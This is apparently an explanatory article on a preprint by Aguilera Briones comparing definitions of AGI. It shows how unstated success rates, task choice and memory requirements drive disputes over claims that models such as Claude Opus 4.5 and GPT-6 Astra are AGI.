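| *Levels of AGI* | No, only Emerging | Rank among skilled adults on most tasks | Unstated |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No | Weaknesses such as long-term memory | No general rate |
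| Skill at learning new kinds of task | No | Low scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles | Measured by a test, with no pass mark for AGI in the preprint |
| Refusal to define AGI | No verdict | Whether a shared definition is possible | None |

The claim passes under only one definition, which Aguilera Briones also reconstructed. That definition doesn't specify the tests, how to combine their results or what counts as success, so a claimant can choose tasks on which current systems do well and a success rate that they already reach.

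Someone arguing that AGI has arrived can compare a system with a "well-educated adult" on chosen tasks. *A Definition of AGI* uses the same phrase but requires the system to match the adult across ten domains, including memory. A system that writes better essays than most graduates but forgets every conversation would fail this definition, even though it would pass a comparison based on essay writing.

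Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing the definitions, scoring them and judging the claim, and describes the result as a plausibility argument that still needs independent scorers. The preprint's verdicts are based on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how a model from late 2026 would do. The ARC-AGI result, for example, is the best entry's score of 24% in a 2025 competition.

At least one of the scores looks too generous. Aguilera Briones rates how easily testers could apply each definition as high, partial or low, and rates *A Definition of AGI* high because it draws on a long tradition of human testing. But under the scoring rules, a definition gets "partial" if its method of combining results remains underspecified, and elsewhere the preprint describes that method, the choice of tests and the weights as open to discretion. None of the five criteria covers reliability separately,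 so a definition can score well without specifying how often a system must succeed.

Aguilera Briones accepts that supporters of the claim could call the stricter definitions too demanding, because a system with a weak memory can fail them even if it handles most of an educated adult's job. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument about which definition should have authority, and asks supporters to make it openly instead of relying on an ambiguous phrase.

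### Which disputes are about reliability

One can test whether a dispute is about reliability by fixing the success rate and seeing whether the two sides would still disagree. Even if everyone required a 95% success rate on any task that counts in a system's favour, and current systems met that standard on every task they can do, the claim that they are AGI would still fail under *A Definition of AGI*. The remaining disagreement would be about which abilities to count, because a system that can't store new memories would still score zero in that domain.

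The result on the ARC-AGI puzzles is more sensitive to the pass mark. A system that solves 24% of them fails if the mark is 50% and passes if it is 20%. People solve the puzzles easily, so few would defend a mark of 20%, but without a stated mark the score cannot show whether the system meets the definition. Under *Levels of AGI*, the two sides could agree on a success rate and still disagree about the share of tasks and the reference group.

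Testers can also appear to disagree about a model's ability when they have only set up their tests differently. Epoch AI notes that METR ran most models with the same agent software but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 models. Two testers using different software may measure different time horizons even if they agree on the tasks and on a 50% success rate. They can settle this by rerunning the tests with the same software, but that wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether memory matters.

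Whether Claude Opus 4.5 counts as AGI could depend on the success rate a reader assumes. The writer Dean Ball claimed that it met OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, and *Planned Obsolescence* disputed this. At a 50% success rate, the model can complete half-day tasks in software and similar fields, but at 80% it can complete only tasks of about 27 minutes, which cover far less of a typical job. METR's time horizons don't settle the dispute, because its tasks leave out most kinds of paid work.

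Similar uncertainty affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which once left OpenAI alone to decide when it had reached AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, the companies announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. Their public statements don't give the reasons. An independent panel would have removed the conflict of interest, but if its members had used the charter's wording, they would still have had to decide for themselves how often a system must succeed before it "outperforms" a person.

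The September 2026 argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI has several of these causes. Greg Brockman presented his view that OpenAI had reached AGI as a personal belief rather than a test result, so it didn't rest on a success rate. Stefan Bauschard questions how much economically valuable work Astra does better than people, so he could reject the claim even if Astra never made a mistake on the tasks it has attempted. Axios's caveat about critical errors in advanced real-world tasks does concern reliability, but counting those errors would settle whether Astra is AGI only if both sides first agreed on how many an AGI may make.
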